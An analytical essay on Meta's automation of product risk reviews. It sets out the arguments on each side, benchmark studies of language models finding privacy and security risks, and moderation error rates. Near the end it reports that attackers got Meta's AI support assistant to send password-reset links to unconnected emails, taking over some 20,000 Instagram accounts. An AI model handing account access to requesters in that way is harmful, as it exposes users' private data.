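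The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, coordinated the June 2025 letter to Ofcom. Its 24 signatories included the child protection charity NSPCC and Arturo Bejar, a former Meta lead for integrity and care. The signatories quoted Krieger on incentives and added that product teams are not trust and safety experts either. They wanted "rigorous and independent scrutiny" of substantial changes to Meta's products, including its recommendation algorithms. They also called Meta's proposed AI untested and unproven.

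Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji make a more fundamental objection. They describe AI as a "pattern-recognition and pattern-replication tool" that can only repeat how people assessed risks in the past. A main purpose of risk assessment is to find new or unintended risks, so they conclude that AI cannot do the job. They think the danger is greater at Meta, because a model trained on the company's past approvals would learn to approve similar products, including chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children. They also argue that technical knowledge of a product is not enough, because a reviewer has to understand the society in which people will use it, including its cultural norms and the groups the product affects.

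The objection is strongest against a system that relies on a company's own earlier decisions, such as the WhatsApp assistant that retrieves approved reviews. It goes too far as a claim about all language models. Developers train these models on much more than one company's files, including accounts of stalking, fraud and abuse, so a model may be able to connect a familiar harm with an unfamiliar feature. Many harms from new products are familiar ones. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji themselves cite Facebook's decision to let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing advertisements. Racial discrimination in housing was well known before that tool existed, so a model might well have raised it. Researchers have to measure how reliably models do this.

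EPIC also wants more than a return to the old process. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that no assessment, whether by AI or by the company's own employees, can override a chief executive who puts profit before safety. They therefore want regulators to require risk assessments, companies to publish them, and independent experts and the public to examine them.

Most people who hold this position leave some room for automation. Krieger thought Meta could improve its reviews by streamlining them but warned about what happens "if you push that too far". The letter's signatories objected to assessments produced "wholly or predominantly" by automation, which does not rule out partial automation. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Charities speak out against Meta’s plans to automate risk assessments*, the foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, called for "expert human oversight", a phrase that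 Meta's officials could also accept. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji leave the least room for automation, since they consider AI unsuited to the task itself.

### Let AI assist while an expert decides

Katie Harbath worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and now runs Anchor Change, a technology policy firm. She told Allyn and Bond that companies need more AI if they want reviews to be both fast and good, because people can only do so much in the time available. She thought automated flagging of risks could reduce duplicated work, but added that humans need to check such systems.

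Zheng and colleagues tested language models on government privacy assessments and reached a similar view. They conclude that the models are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments and should instead support people, with structured steps and a way to trace each suggestion to its evidence. They agree with Meta's officials that a privacy assessment takes a lot of work, and expertise that many teams lack, and that modern data systems are often too complicated for any one person or team to assess unaided.

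Their "not yet" leaves open the possibility of full automation later, since they describe their benchmark as a foundation for automating the whole process responsibly. They tested four small open models and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of a commercial model, so stronger systems might do better. But drawing on earlier research, they also write that people need to stay actively engaged to preserve their agency and accountability, even if a model could reach satisfactory accuracy without them.

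This arrangement may catch more risks than an expert working alone, because the expert and the model may miss different ones. Suppose a project has 20 real risks, of which the expert alone would miss six and the model alone would miss ten. If their misses are unrelated and the expert accepts every correct suggestion, together they would miss only about three, because the model would catch about half of the six she misses. If they tend to miss the same risks, the gain is smaller.

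The gain can also disappear if the list makes the expert less thorough. People tend to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, which is called automation bias. If the expert searched less carefully because she had the list, and missed 12 of the 20 risks on her own, she and the model would together miss about six. That is no better than the expert alone, and the company would be paying for both.

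Defenders of automation by default can object that every project still waits for a person under this arrangement, even though software may shorten each review. Critics of automation by default can object that an overworked expert with 40 prepared cases a day will approve nearly all of them, so her approval means little. Both objections depend on how much time the company gives her, and addressing one strengthens the other. If she has an hour per case instead of five minutes, she can think about each one rather than mostly just signing off, but projects wait longer.

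"Human checks" can also mean either that an expert decides each case or that people supervise the system as a whole by testing it, auditing some of its decisions and correcting its rules. Harbath's published remarks fit either reading. In content moderation, the Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* leans towards supervision of the system. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, sees large potential benefits in the company's newer AI models, including finding violations on a scale that human review cannot reach. It asks for more assessment of the models, publication of the findings and independent oversight.

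Meta's audits of automated decisions are a form of supervision, so the company can truthfully say that people oversee its reviews. But an audit after launch would not stop the contact feature from showing the woman's new account to her former partner, though it might help protect later users.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about values. Two people could agree on every error rate and still disagree about how long to delay a useful feature to prevent one serious harm. The positions also rest on different beliefs about five factual questions. The expectations in this table follow from the arguments above, but the people who hold these positions have not stated them as formal predictions.

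| Question | Automate by default | Expert approval by default | AI assists, expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI find the risks? | Yes, more consistently than people and earlier | It finds familiar risks but misses new ones and those that depend on social context | It finds enough to help an expert but not enough to replace one yet |
| Does sorting work? | Yes, serious cases reach an expert | No, product teams describe risky projects as routine | Errors matter less, because an expert decides every case |
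| Do people catch the system's errors? | Yes, through expert checks and audits | Rarely, once few experts remain | Yes, if they have time and can see the evidence behind each suggestion |
| Is the review independent? | Sufficiently, because people write the rules and oversee the system | No, the team that wants to launch supplies the answers | Yes, if the expert can refuse a project |
| Who is responsible? | The people who design and oversee the system | The company's leaders, who may use automation to avoid blame | The expert who decides, together with the company |

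How much harm sorting errors do depends on how many risks the AI reviewer finds. If it found nearly every risk, a dangerous project that received an automated decision would still get the right requirements. If it misses many, users depend on dangerous projects reaching an expert, and on that expert looking for risks beyond the model's list.

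## Do AI reviewers find the risks that experts find?

Meta has not said how many risks its AI reviewer misses, so the best evidence comes from researchers who asked language models to assess systems that experts had already assessed, then compared the models' answers with the experts'. These tests used publicly available models on other organisations' systems, so they can't give an error rate for Meta, but they show which kinds of risk models tend to find and which they tend to miss.

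### Comparing a model's list with an agency's

US federal agencies must publish privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for systems that collect personal information, which gives researchers a supply of expert answers. Zheng and colleagues used them to build PIA-Bench, which they call the first open benchmark for the task. They discarded most of the 499 documents because a model reading them would have seen the agency's answers along with the question. In 361 they could not reliably isolate the privacy analysis, and in another 65 it alternated with the description of the system.

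In the remaining 73, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked 451 passages in which the agency named a privacy risk and 831 in which it named a measure against one. The researchers checked this step against human annotations of 151 sections from three PIAs. The model had found 96% of the relevant passages and marked no wrong ones.

The researchers withheld the marked passages and gave five other models the description of each system, arranged under headings such as purpose, recipients and retention. Each model listed up to ten risks and ten mitigations. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, then decided which items matched the agency's. These are the scores when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

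| Model | Risks: precision | Risks: recall | Risks: F1 | Mitigations: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| List from a random other PIA | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.4 mini had the best F1 scores, at 0.397 for risks and 0.423 for mitigations. Mitigations may be easier to find because standard ones such as encryption recur across systems, while many risks depend on what a particular system does.

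Recall, the share of documented risks that a model finds, matters most to a company worried about missed risks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had higher recall than GPT-5.4 mini, though more of the risks it reported were false alarms. Llama still missed 53% of the risks that the agencies had documented.

### Why a valid risk can count as an error

GPT-5.5 compared each model's list only with the agency's list. Nobody examined the unmatched items to see whether they were real risks.

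Suppose experts list six risks in the messaging app's contact feature and a model reports ten, of which four match. The model's precision is 4/10 = 0.40 and its recall is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. One of its six unmatched items is that the suggestions could reveal who attends the same union meetings. The experts had not thought of that, so it lowers the model's precision as much as a nonsensical item would. If a panel then checks the six unmatched items and accepts three, the model's precision rises to 0.70 with the same answers, and there are now nine known risks, of which the model found seven and the experts six.

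In security work, threat modelling means going through a system's design and listing how it could fail or how someone could attack it. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, one of several studies of threat modelling, tested three models (OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Anthropic's Sonnet) on 24 system descriptions with a reference list of 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats that were missing from the list, but their output still lacked the depth and reliability of threat models made by experts. Unlisted threats are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models' findings and the reference list.

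The scoring rules in PIA-Bench also lower the models' scores. The 73 assessments average about six risk passages each. If a model listed the maximum of ten risks for a system with six documented ones, its precision could not exceed 0.60 even if it found all six. Zheng and colleagues also told the judge to be strict, to reject doubtful matches and to use each item only once, so a model that described two of the agency's risks in one broad sentence would get credit for only one. The researchers describe no human check of these matches.

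All 73 assessments were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which could also have raised the scores.

The agencies' lists are also an imperfect standard because each agency was writing about its own system, for publication, and had some reason to present it well. In 95 passages, the agencies stated that they had found no risk. A model that correctly identified a risk in one of these passages still received a lower precision score.

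The biggest gap in the test is that no second expert assessed the same systems. The best model's F1 of 0.40 would be close to human performance if another privacy specialist had matched the agencies with an F1 of 0.50, but far below it if the specialist had scored 0.90.

There is some reason to expect disagreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people to rate how private various texts were, from one to five. They agreed little with one another, and the ratings from 13 language models were closer to the average human rating than people's ratings were to each other. But privacy experts looking for risks in a system might agree more than these survey participants did when judging how sensitive a text was.

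### Common security risks and missing rights

The results differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. For each of the 181 risks that they could assign to a single topic, Zheng and colleagues counted how often the models missed it in 30 attempts (five models, two prompts and three runs each). About a third of these risks concerned security breaches and unauthorised access, and the models missed them in 30.5% of attempts.

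They missed 91.2% of the risks in another topic, which covers barriers to people seeing their data, correcting errors, or challenging a decision. In the contact feature, for example, a user might be unable to find out why the app keeps suggesting her to a stranger, or to make it stop.

Across all models and prompts, average recall was about 0.33, so the models missed about two-thirds of the documented risks. If the 181 risks are typical, the models must have missed around 86% of the risks outside security.

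The researchers conclude that models find common, broadly defined security risks more reliably than risks to individual rights. That is probably right, but the design of the test may exaggerate the difference. The models had to support each risk with an exact quotation from the system description. For a data breach, a model could quote the statement that the server stores home addresses, but if the agency has no process for correcting errors, the description may not mention it.

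The researchers also arranged the system descriptions under eight headings, none of which covered people's rights, so the models may never have received text about how to request a correction. Agency staff, by contrast, filled in forms that listed questions about privacy risks by topic.

A company could easily deal with part of this problem by adding a question about correction and appeals to every automated review, but it can't add a question about a risk that nobody has thought of. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models from six AI tools. The threats somewhat resembled those that people had documented, but the tools performed poorly by comparison, and worst on threats that take an expert to find.

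Models do much better when the question is precise and the answer is in the text they are given. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Shein. A privacy policy is a company's public statement of how it uses personal data. The researchers tested each model with a short prompt and with a detailed one that defined the terms.

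One task was to check whether each policy contained the information that Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. The researchers read the policies themselves to establish the correct answers. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, while an older specialised tool scored 0.48. The older tool often missed required statements that were phrased unusually, but the models could recognise them. On a more detailed check that added the rules for data obtained from third parties, the best model scored 0.90 and the corresponding tool 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored lower than that tool when it had only the short prompt.

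Both models did badly at finding contradictions within a policy. The four combinations of model and prompt flagged 120 contradictions, but the researchers accepted only 18 after checking them by hand. Precision ranged from 9.1% to 26.3%. One real contradiction was in TikTok's policy, which ruled out sharing data for certain targeted advertising but elsewhere allowed sharing with business partners for advertising. In one false alarm, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming its Irish company as the service provider for European users but its US company as the contact for privacy questions.

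The models were still an improvement on the specialised tools for this task, which found no real contradictions. The researchers had no complete list of contradictions, so nobody knows how many the models missed.

Checking a policy for a required statement is like checking a project against a written requirement, which is the part of product review that Meta's officials say they have automated. Finding a contradiction is harder, because the reviewer has to compare two passages that may be pages apart and work out whether both can be true. Predicting harm is harder still, because it depends partly on information about people that isn't in the document. The messaging app's policy could pass the disclosure check by stating accurately that the company uses location to suggest contacts, even if those suggestions were dangerous.

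### Hazards outside the assigned task

Sometimes a model leaves out a hazard that it can identify because its instructions are about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 invented radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening problem, such as trapped air in the chest compressing a lung.

When Shin asked four models for all clinically significant findings, they reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported that problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When he told them to report only the nodule, none ever mentioned the life-threatening problem. The models completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91% of cases.

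The same effect appeared in a parallel set of 36 driving scenarios, but it was weaker. Shin attributes the difference to the driving hazards being easier to notice.

One objection is that a model that discusses only the nodule is following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things in the same way. In one well-known experiment, observers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit because the experimenters had told them to count basketball passes. The reply is reasonable, but the strictest instruction in his study is still weak evidence about accidental omissions, because it forbade the models to mention anything else. The request for a detailed work-up is better evidence, because it had no such restriction and an engineer might write a similar instruction without seeing the danger.

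Automated product reviews could easily contain such instructions. If the messaging app's company asks a model whether the contact feature meets its rules on storing location data, the model may correctly answer that the data is deleted after 14 days. The answer may leave out the suggestions themselves, even if the model would have flagged them in response to a more open question.

Shin also tested a remedy. He had GPT-4o mini write 24 narrow reports, all of which omitted the hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each report alongside the original case and looked for any critical omissions. It found the hazard in all 24 cases, and raised three false alerts on 24 similar cases without a second hazard. This strongly supports following a narrow check with an open-ended one, which requires only one more use of a model.

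A product review would probably benefit less. In Shin's cases the hazard was in the text, and the second model only had to recognise its importance. The documents for the contact feature don't mention a violent partner, so a model has to think of that possibility itself. The prompt in PIA-Bench was already open-ended. It told the models to be comprehensive and list every genuine risk, but they still missed most of the risks the agencies had found.

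Shin's evidence also has limits. He worked alone, built the cases from templates and used two language models to score the answers, spot-checking the scores by hand. Both scoring models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were among the models he tested. Haiku's main results did not change when he rescored its answers without Haiku as a judge.

### Larger models and simulated teams

Defenders of automation can object that PIA-Bench mostly tests weak models. Zheng and colleagues used two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, to prepare the test and judge the answers, but did not test either as a reviewer. They also did not test any frontier models, the most capable ones available.

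They argue that larger models and more reasoning won't be enough, but their evidence is thin. Doubling the size of the Qwen model raised its F1 for risks by 0.100 with the plain prompt but by only 0.028 with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning changed the five models' scores by between −0.004 and +0.077. The gains were uneven among these small models, and a model many times larger could behave quite differently.

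Stronger models had mixed results on related tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Aryal and colleagues considered state of the art in January 2026, were very good at disclosure checks and poor at finding contradictions. Shin gave 24 of his radiology cases to three flagship models. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second hazard in 83% to 96% of cases despite a narrow instruction, and in 96% even when the instruction explicitly forbade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9%. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, never reported it, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared. So a company could not assume that a newer or more expensive model would report a hazard unprompted, and would have to test the model it planned to use.

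A company would also have to choose between more false alarms and more missed threats. A project description from Carleton University compares five models on security threats in 5G mobile networks. Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer threats than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2, but raised more false alarms. The five models had similar F1 scores, and the highest accuracy was 72%. A company that wanted to avoid missed risks would have done better with Sonar or Gemini.

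Several models working together may find more risks than a single model. LINDDUN GO is a card-based method for finding privacy threats, in which a team takes one type of threat at a time and discusses whether it applies to the system. *PILLAR* (2024) presents a tool that simulates this discussion. The user chooses how many cards to draw, and for each card, several AI agents with different areas of expertise discuss the threat, using LINDDUN's diagrams of how such threats arise. The agents may run on models from different companies.

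*Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulated team with a single agent, using many models. The team's results were more accurate and more complete. Models running on a company's own computers could also match cloud models, which would help a company that doesn't want to send unreleased designs to an outside supplier. The four researchers who ran the comparison had also developed the tool, so an outside test would be more convincing. A company also can't tell from an improvement over one agent how many threats the team still misses.

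Combining models finds more of the contradictions in privacy policies, but it also produces more false alarms. Of the 18 real contradictions, 15 were found by only one of the four combinations of model and prompt. A company that ran just the most precise combination would have missed most of them. Running all four would have found all 18, but also 102 false alarms. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would have needed 17 hours to reject the false alarms for ten policies.

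### What changes when a person chooses the risks

In all these tests the model worked without a person. Privy, the tool that Lee and colleagues tested on practitioners without privacy expertise, offers suggestions and leaves the assessment to a person.

Each participant assessed one of two invented products, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that lets users choose who sees a post by typing something like "+friends in music groups, -relatives". They had 25 minutes to describe the three privacy risks they considered most important to address, and 15 minutes to propose countermeasures. Half could ask GPT-4.1 for suggestions, and it gave one example for each of 12 types of risk. The other half had a template that explained the same 12 types.

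Thirteen privacy experts rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing which version each participant had used. The risks participants identified with AI suggestions averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for those identified with the template. Ratings of whether the countermeasures addressed the risks averaged 4.37 with AI suggestions and 3.35 with the template.

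This is good evidence that a model's suggestions help people who are not privacy experts, such as most members of product teams. If a company has decided to let product teams assess their own projects, those teams will probably do it better with a tool like Privy than with a form.

The experts rated what the participants had chosen and written, so the scores partly measure human judgement, and the study does not show that GPT-4.1 could do the job alone. Suppose that five of the model's 12 suggestions for a product are good and seven are poor. A participant who picks three good ones hands in an assessment with no poor suggestions, while an automated review that used all 12 would include seven.

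Each participant also named exactly three risks, so nobody was penalized for missing a fourth, more serious one. In an automated review, that omission would matter most. The study also compared the assisted group only with other non-experts, who used a template, so it doesn't show whether the assisted group did as well as a privacy expert would have.

Privy also makes users think before they accept a suggestion. They must rate each risk's relevance and severity before including it, and for countermeasures the tool asks questions instead of supplying answers. An "instant decision" like the one on Meta's slide has no such step. Some participants still worried about relying on Privy too much. One deliberately wrote down ideas before looking at the suggestions, and another warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever the tool offered.

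The participants were poor judges of their own work. They considered their countermeasures effective for 78% of the risks, but the experts' average rating on that question was 3.86, a little below "slightly agree". The participants also found the two versions about equally useful, although the experts saw a clear difference in quality. So a product team's satisfaction with its review tool is weak evidence that the reviews are good.

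### Which risks a company could leave to a model

On this evidence, models are reliable mainly at checks where there is a written standard and the material under review contains the answer. A company could probably use a model to check the messaging app's 90-day storage against a 14-day rule, if the design documents or the code state the storage period.

Theft of the location log is a common type of security risk, and the models tested, most of them small, found such risks about 70% of the time. A stronger model would probably do better, but three in ten is too many to miss if no expert reviews the project afterwards. A model would be much more likely to overlook that users can't find out why the app suggests them to strangers, unless the company asked about it directly. It might also report a problem because two documents describe the feature in different words, and a person would have to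 check whether the difference mattered.

It is harder to predict whether a model would find the danger from the violent partner, because none of these studies measured how often models miss harm that one user of an app does to another. A model might well name the danger if asked an open question. But if the company asked only whether the feature met its location rules, Shin's results suggest that many models would answer that question without mentioning the danger.

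## Error rates of automated decisions already in use

Meta has not published error rates for its automated risk reviews, but social media platforms publish some for content enforcement, the removal of posts and accounts that break their rules. Software makes most of these decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The figures therefore give some idea of how often automated decisions are wrong when a company relies on them every day.

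The comparison has a serious weakness. If software wrongly removes a post, the author usually notices and can appeal, and the platform can restore the post. Nobody appeals a mistaken launch approval, because the product team wanted it and the woman whose former partner could find her through the hypothetical messaging app doesn't know that a review took place.

But the product team might well complain about requirements it considered unnecessary. A company that corrected its AI reviewer mainly in response to complaints would hear about false alarms but not missed risks, so it would probably make the reviewer more lenient. In content enforcement, a missed risk is a harmful post that stays up, and platforms' published figures cover this kind of error least well.

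### Meta's claims for its newer systems

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

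Meta's statement that its AI found "twice as much" violating content as people did does not show how much the AI missed. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break the solicitation rule. If people found 450 of them, the AI found 900 and missed 100. If people found 100, the AI found 200 and missed 800. Meta does not say how many posts broke the rule or how many the AI and people each found.

The 60% is just as hard to interpret, because the error rate could have fallen from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Meta also doesn't define a mistake. If the rate is the share of removals that were wrong, the number of wrongful removals may have fallen by much less than 60%. For example, suppose people removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A system that made twice as many correct removals, 1,800, with an error rate of 4% would still remove 75 posts wrongly.

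Meta chose which tests to describe in March, and the averages it gave later are much less impressive, at 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Meta cited these averages in reply to its employees' criticism. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the available accounts don't explain how Meta ran those tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Meta had already given the same figures to the Financial Times in June, and in November it presented them as its latest results.

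The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars annually. The Decoder dates the takeover of the first half to 2025, but World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* dates it to 2026, which fits better with Meta saying in March that its systems were in early tests.

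The half is a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all posts. Meta's older software already settled many cases by itself, so the ones left for people were probably harder than average. Neither summary breaks the cases down by type, so the language models may have handled the easiest half.

Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it has consistently outperformed current methods. This is a sensible condition, and a company could also apply it to an AI reviewer of product launches. But if current methods are poor, a system can outperform them and still make many errors, so outsiders need the error rates as well as the comparison.

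### What Meta's accuracy figures count

Meta publishes the precision of its content enforcement as a whole, which here means the share of removals that were correct. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of content the company has acted on. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Instagram's precision may have improved while Meta was moving work to language models. This is some evidence that the new systems haven't made enforcement much worse overall, although precision could have fallen in particular languages. The figures combine decisions by people and software, so they don't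 isolate the language models' contribution.

About one in ten of Meta's removals is wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the same errors at less than 0.1% of all content that users produced. Both figures can be correct, because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Meta still counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

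A company could make its risk reviews look accurate in the same way. If 20 of 1,800 projects were dangerous and the AI reviewer approved every project without conditions, it would miss all 20 and still be correct in 98.9% of its decisions.

Large categories can also dominate an average. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If Facebook removed 400 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 50% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore calculates precision for each type of violation before it adds up its errors. Error rates for risk reviews would also need to be calculated separately by category, or the results for thousands of trivial projects would hide those for the few serious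 ones.

Precision does not cover harmful posts that Meta failed to remove, so Meta also estimates prevalence, the percentage of all content views that were of violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If that is correct, the drop is the best evidence in Meta's reports that language models reduce missed violations.

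However, the method of measurement may have changed over the same period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta had previously attributed some apparent increases in prevalence to changes in how it trained reviewers. If a new labelling system recognises less nudity, measured prevalence will fall even though users see the same posts. A company that used similar models to review projects and to audit those reviews would have the same problem, because both models might miss the same risks.

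According to the same report, a bug in late 2025 more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period. Meta evidently noticed, perhaps because wrongful removals lead to complaints and show up in its samples. By contrast, product teams would not complain if a bug made an AI reviewer skip questions about children.

### Error indicators under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show how much readers can learn from these indicators.

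TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The total includes videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. If the percentages apply to the whole total, the calculation is:

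- Automated removals: 112 million × 0.938 ≈ 105 million
- Wrongful automated removals: 105 million × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

That is nearly 14,000 wrongful removals a day, from a system that is right more than 97% of the time.

The reliability of the 2.4% error rate depends on how TikTok checked its decisions. If people re-examined a random sample, the figure is a reasonable estimate. If TikTok counted a removal as correct unless the user appealed successfully, the true rate is probably higher, since many people won't bother to appeal over a comment. Either way, the figure covers only content that the software removed. The software could have missed half of all violating videos even if 97.6% of its removals were correct.

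The 97.6% and 91% figures also do not show that TikTok's software is better than Meta's. TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's covers decisions by people and software worldwide. The two companies have different rules and mixes of content, too.

The EU has introduced common reporting rules to make such reports easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of data quality since that change, and it covers the EU's eight largest social media platforms. As its title suggests, the common rules have not yet produced orderly data. Part of the difficulty arises within the companies. Meta, for example, writes in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it sometimes could not separate Facebook's data from those of its other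 services.

### What appeals reveal

Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. These figures cover decisions by both people and software, so the 30% is not a reversal rate for automated decisions alone.

If a platform reverses 30% of the moderation decisions that users appeal, its overall error rate may be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 20,000 justified appeals and 45,000 unjustified ones. If it judges all of them correctly, it reverses 31% of the appealed decisions, although only 10% of its removals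 were wrong. The other 80,000 wrongful removals are not corrected because nobody appeals them.

Users can take a dispute further, to independent bodies outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The higher rate is unsurprising because only determined users get that far. One of these bodies also hears complaints about harmful posts that a platform has left up, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), so outsiders can challenge missed violations.

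The Oversight Board's older cases include both wrongful removals and missed violations. A nudity detector on Instagram removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture. After the Board took up the case, Meta improved its software. In one 30-day period in 2023, the improved software sent to human review 2,500 posts that the earlier version would have removed. In a Polish case, the software missed a post encouraging transgender people to kill themselves because the post used an image of a curtain and coded phrases. The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up.

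In both cases, people outside Meta could see the post and judge the decision. They can't do that with an approved product proposal, because Meta keeps it confidential.

Appeals also help only if somebody answers them. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. Across all the platforms it monitors, users said they had appealed in 296 cases, and the group could document a response in only 98. These are only the cases that one group could collect, and Infobae cautions that they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. But they fit an employee's account, in the Guardian interviews that Harrison Dupré describes, that it had become much harder to reach someone at Meta who could fix a difficult case. Some moderation teams had shrunk to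 two-thirds or half their earlier size.

### The Instagram takeovers and the attribution problem

Even when a launch causes serious harm, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an automated review was to blame, as in a 2026 incident involving Meta's AI support assistant.

Meta launched an AI assistant worldwide in March that could reset passwords, and had begun offering it to some users in the US and Canada who could not log in. Attackers found that they could get into other people's Instagram accounts by asking the assistant for access. The recovery tool sent password reset links to email addresses unconnected to the account, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the attackers took over the dormant Instagram profile of the Obama White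 House and the account of a senior member of the US Space Force.

Meta confirmed the flaw in a filing with the attorney general of Maine. The filing lists 20,225 affected people, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. The filing dates the incident to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta found the flaw on 31 May. Meta said it had no evidence of what information the attackers saw, but the accounts contained private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. Meta disabled the recovery tool and required affected users to reset their passwords.

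The assistant came out a year after Meta began automating its risk reviews, but the public accounts don't establish whether an automated review approved it. The product team might have received an instant decision that didn't require verifying email addresses. An expert might have examined the assistant and missed the flaw. Or the review might have required verification, and the engineers might have built it incorrectly or broken it in an update after the review.

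Automated review would be at fault if the instant decision was the cause, and perhaps also if the engineers built the check wrongly and nobody outside the team tested it. Knowing whether the product uses AI does not help decide between these explanations, because people may have carefully reviewed an AI support assistant, and an ordinary settings page can receive an automated decision.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing the review record, if it shows whether a person examined the project, which requirements the team received, who tested them, and what changed afterwards. The record wouldn't prove that an expert would have done better. To test that, Meta could give the original proposal to experts who don't know about the attack and count how many ask for email verification.

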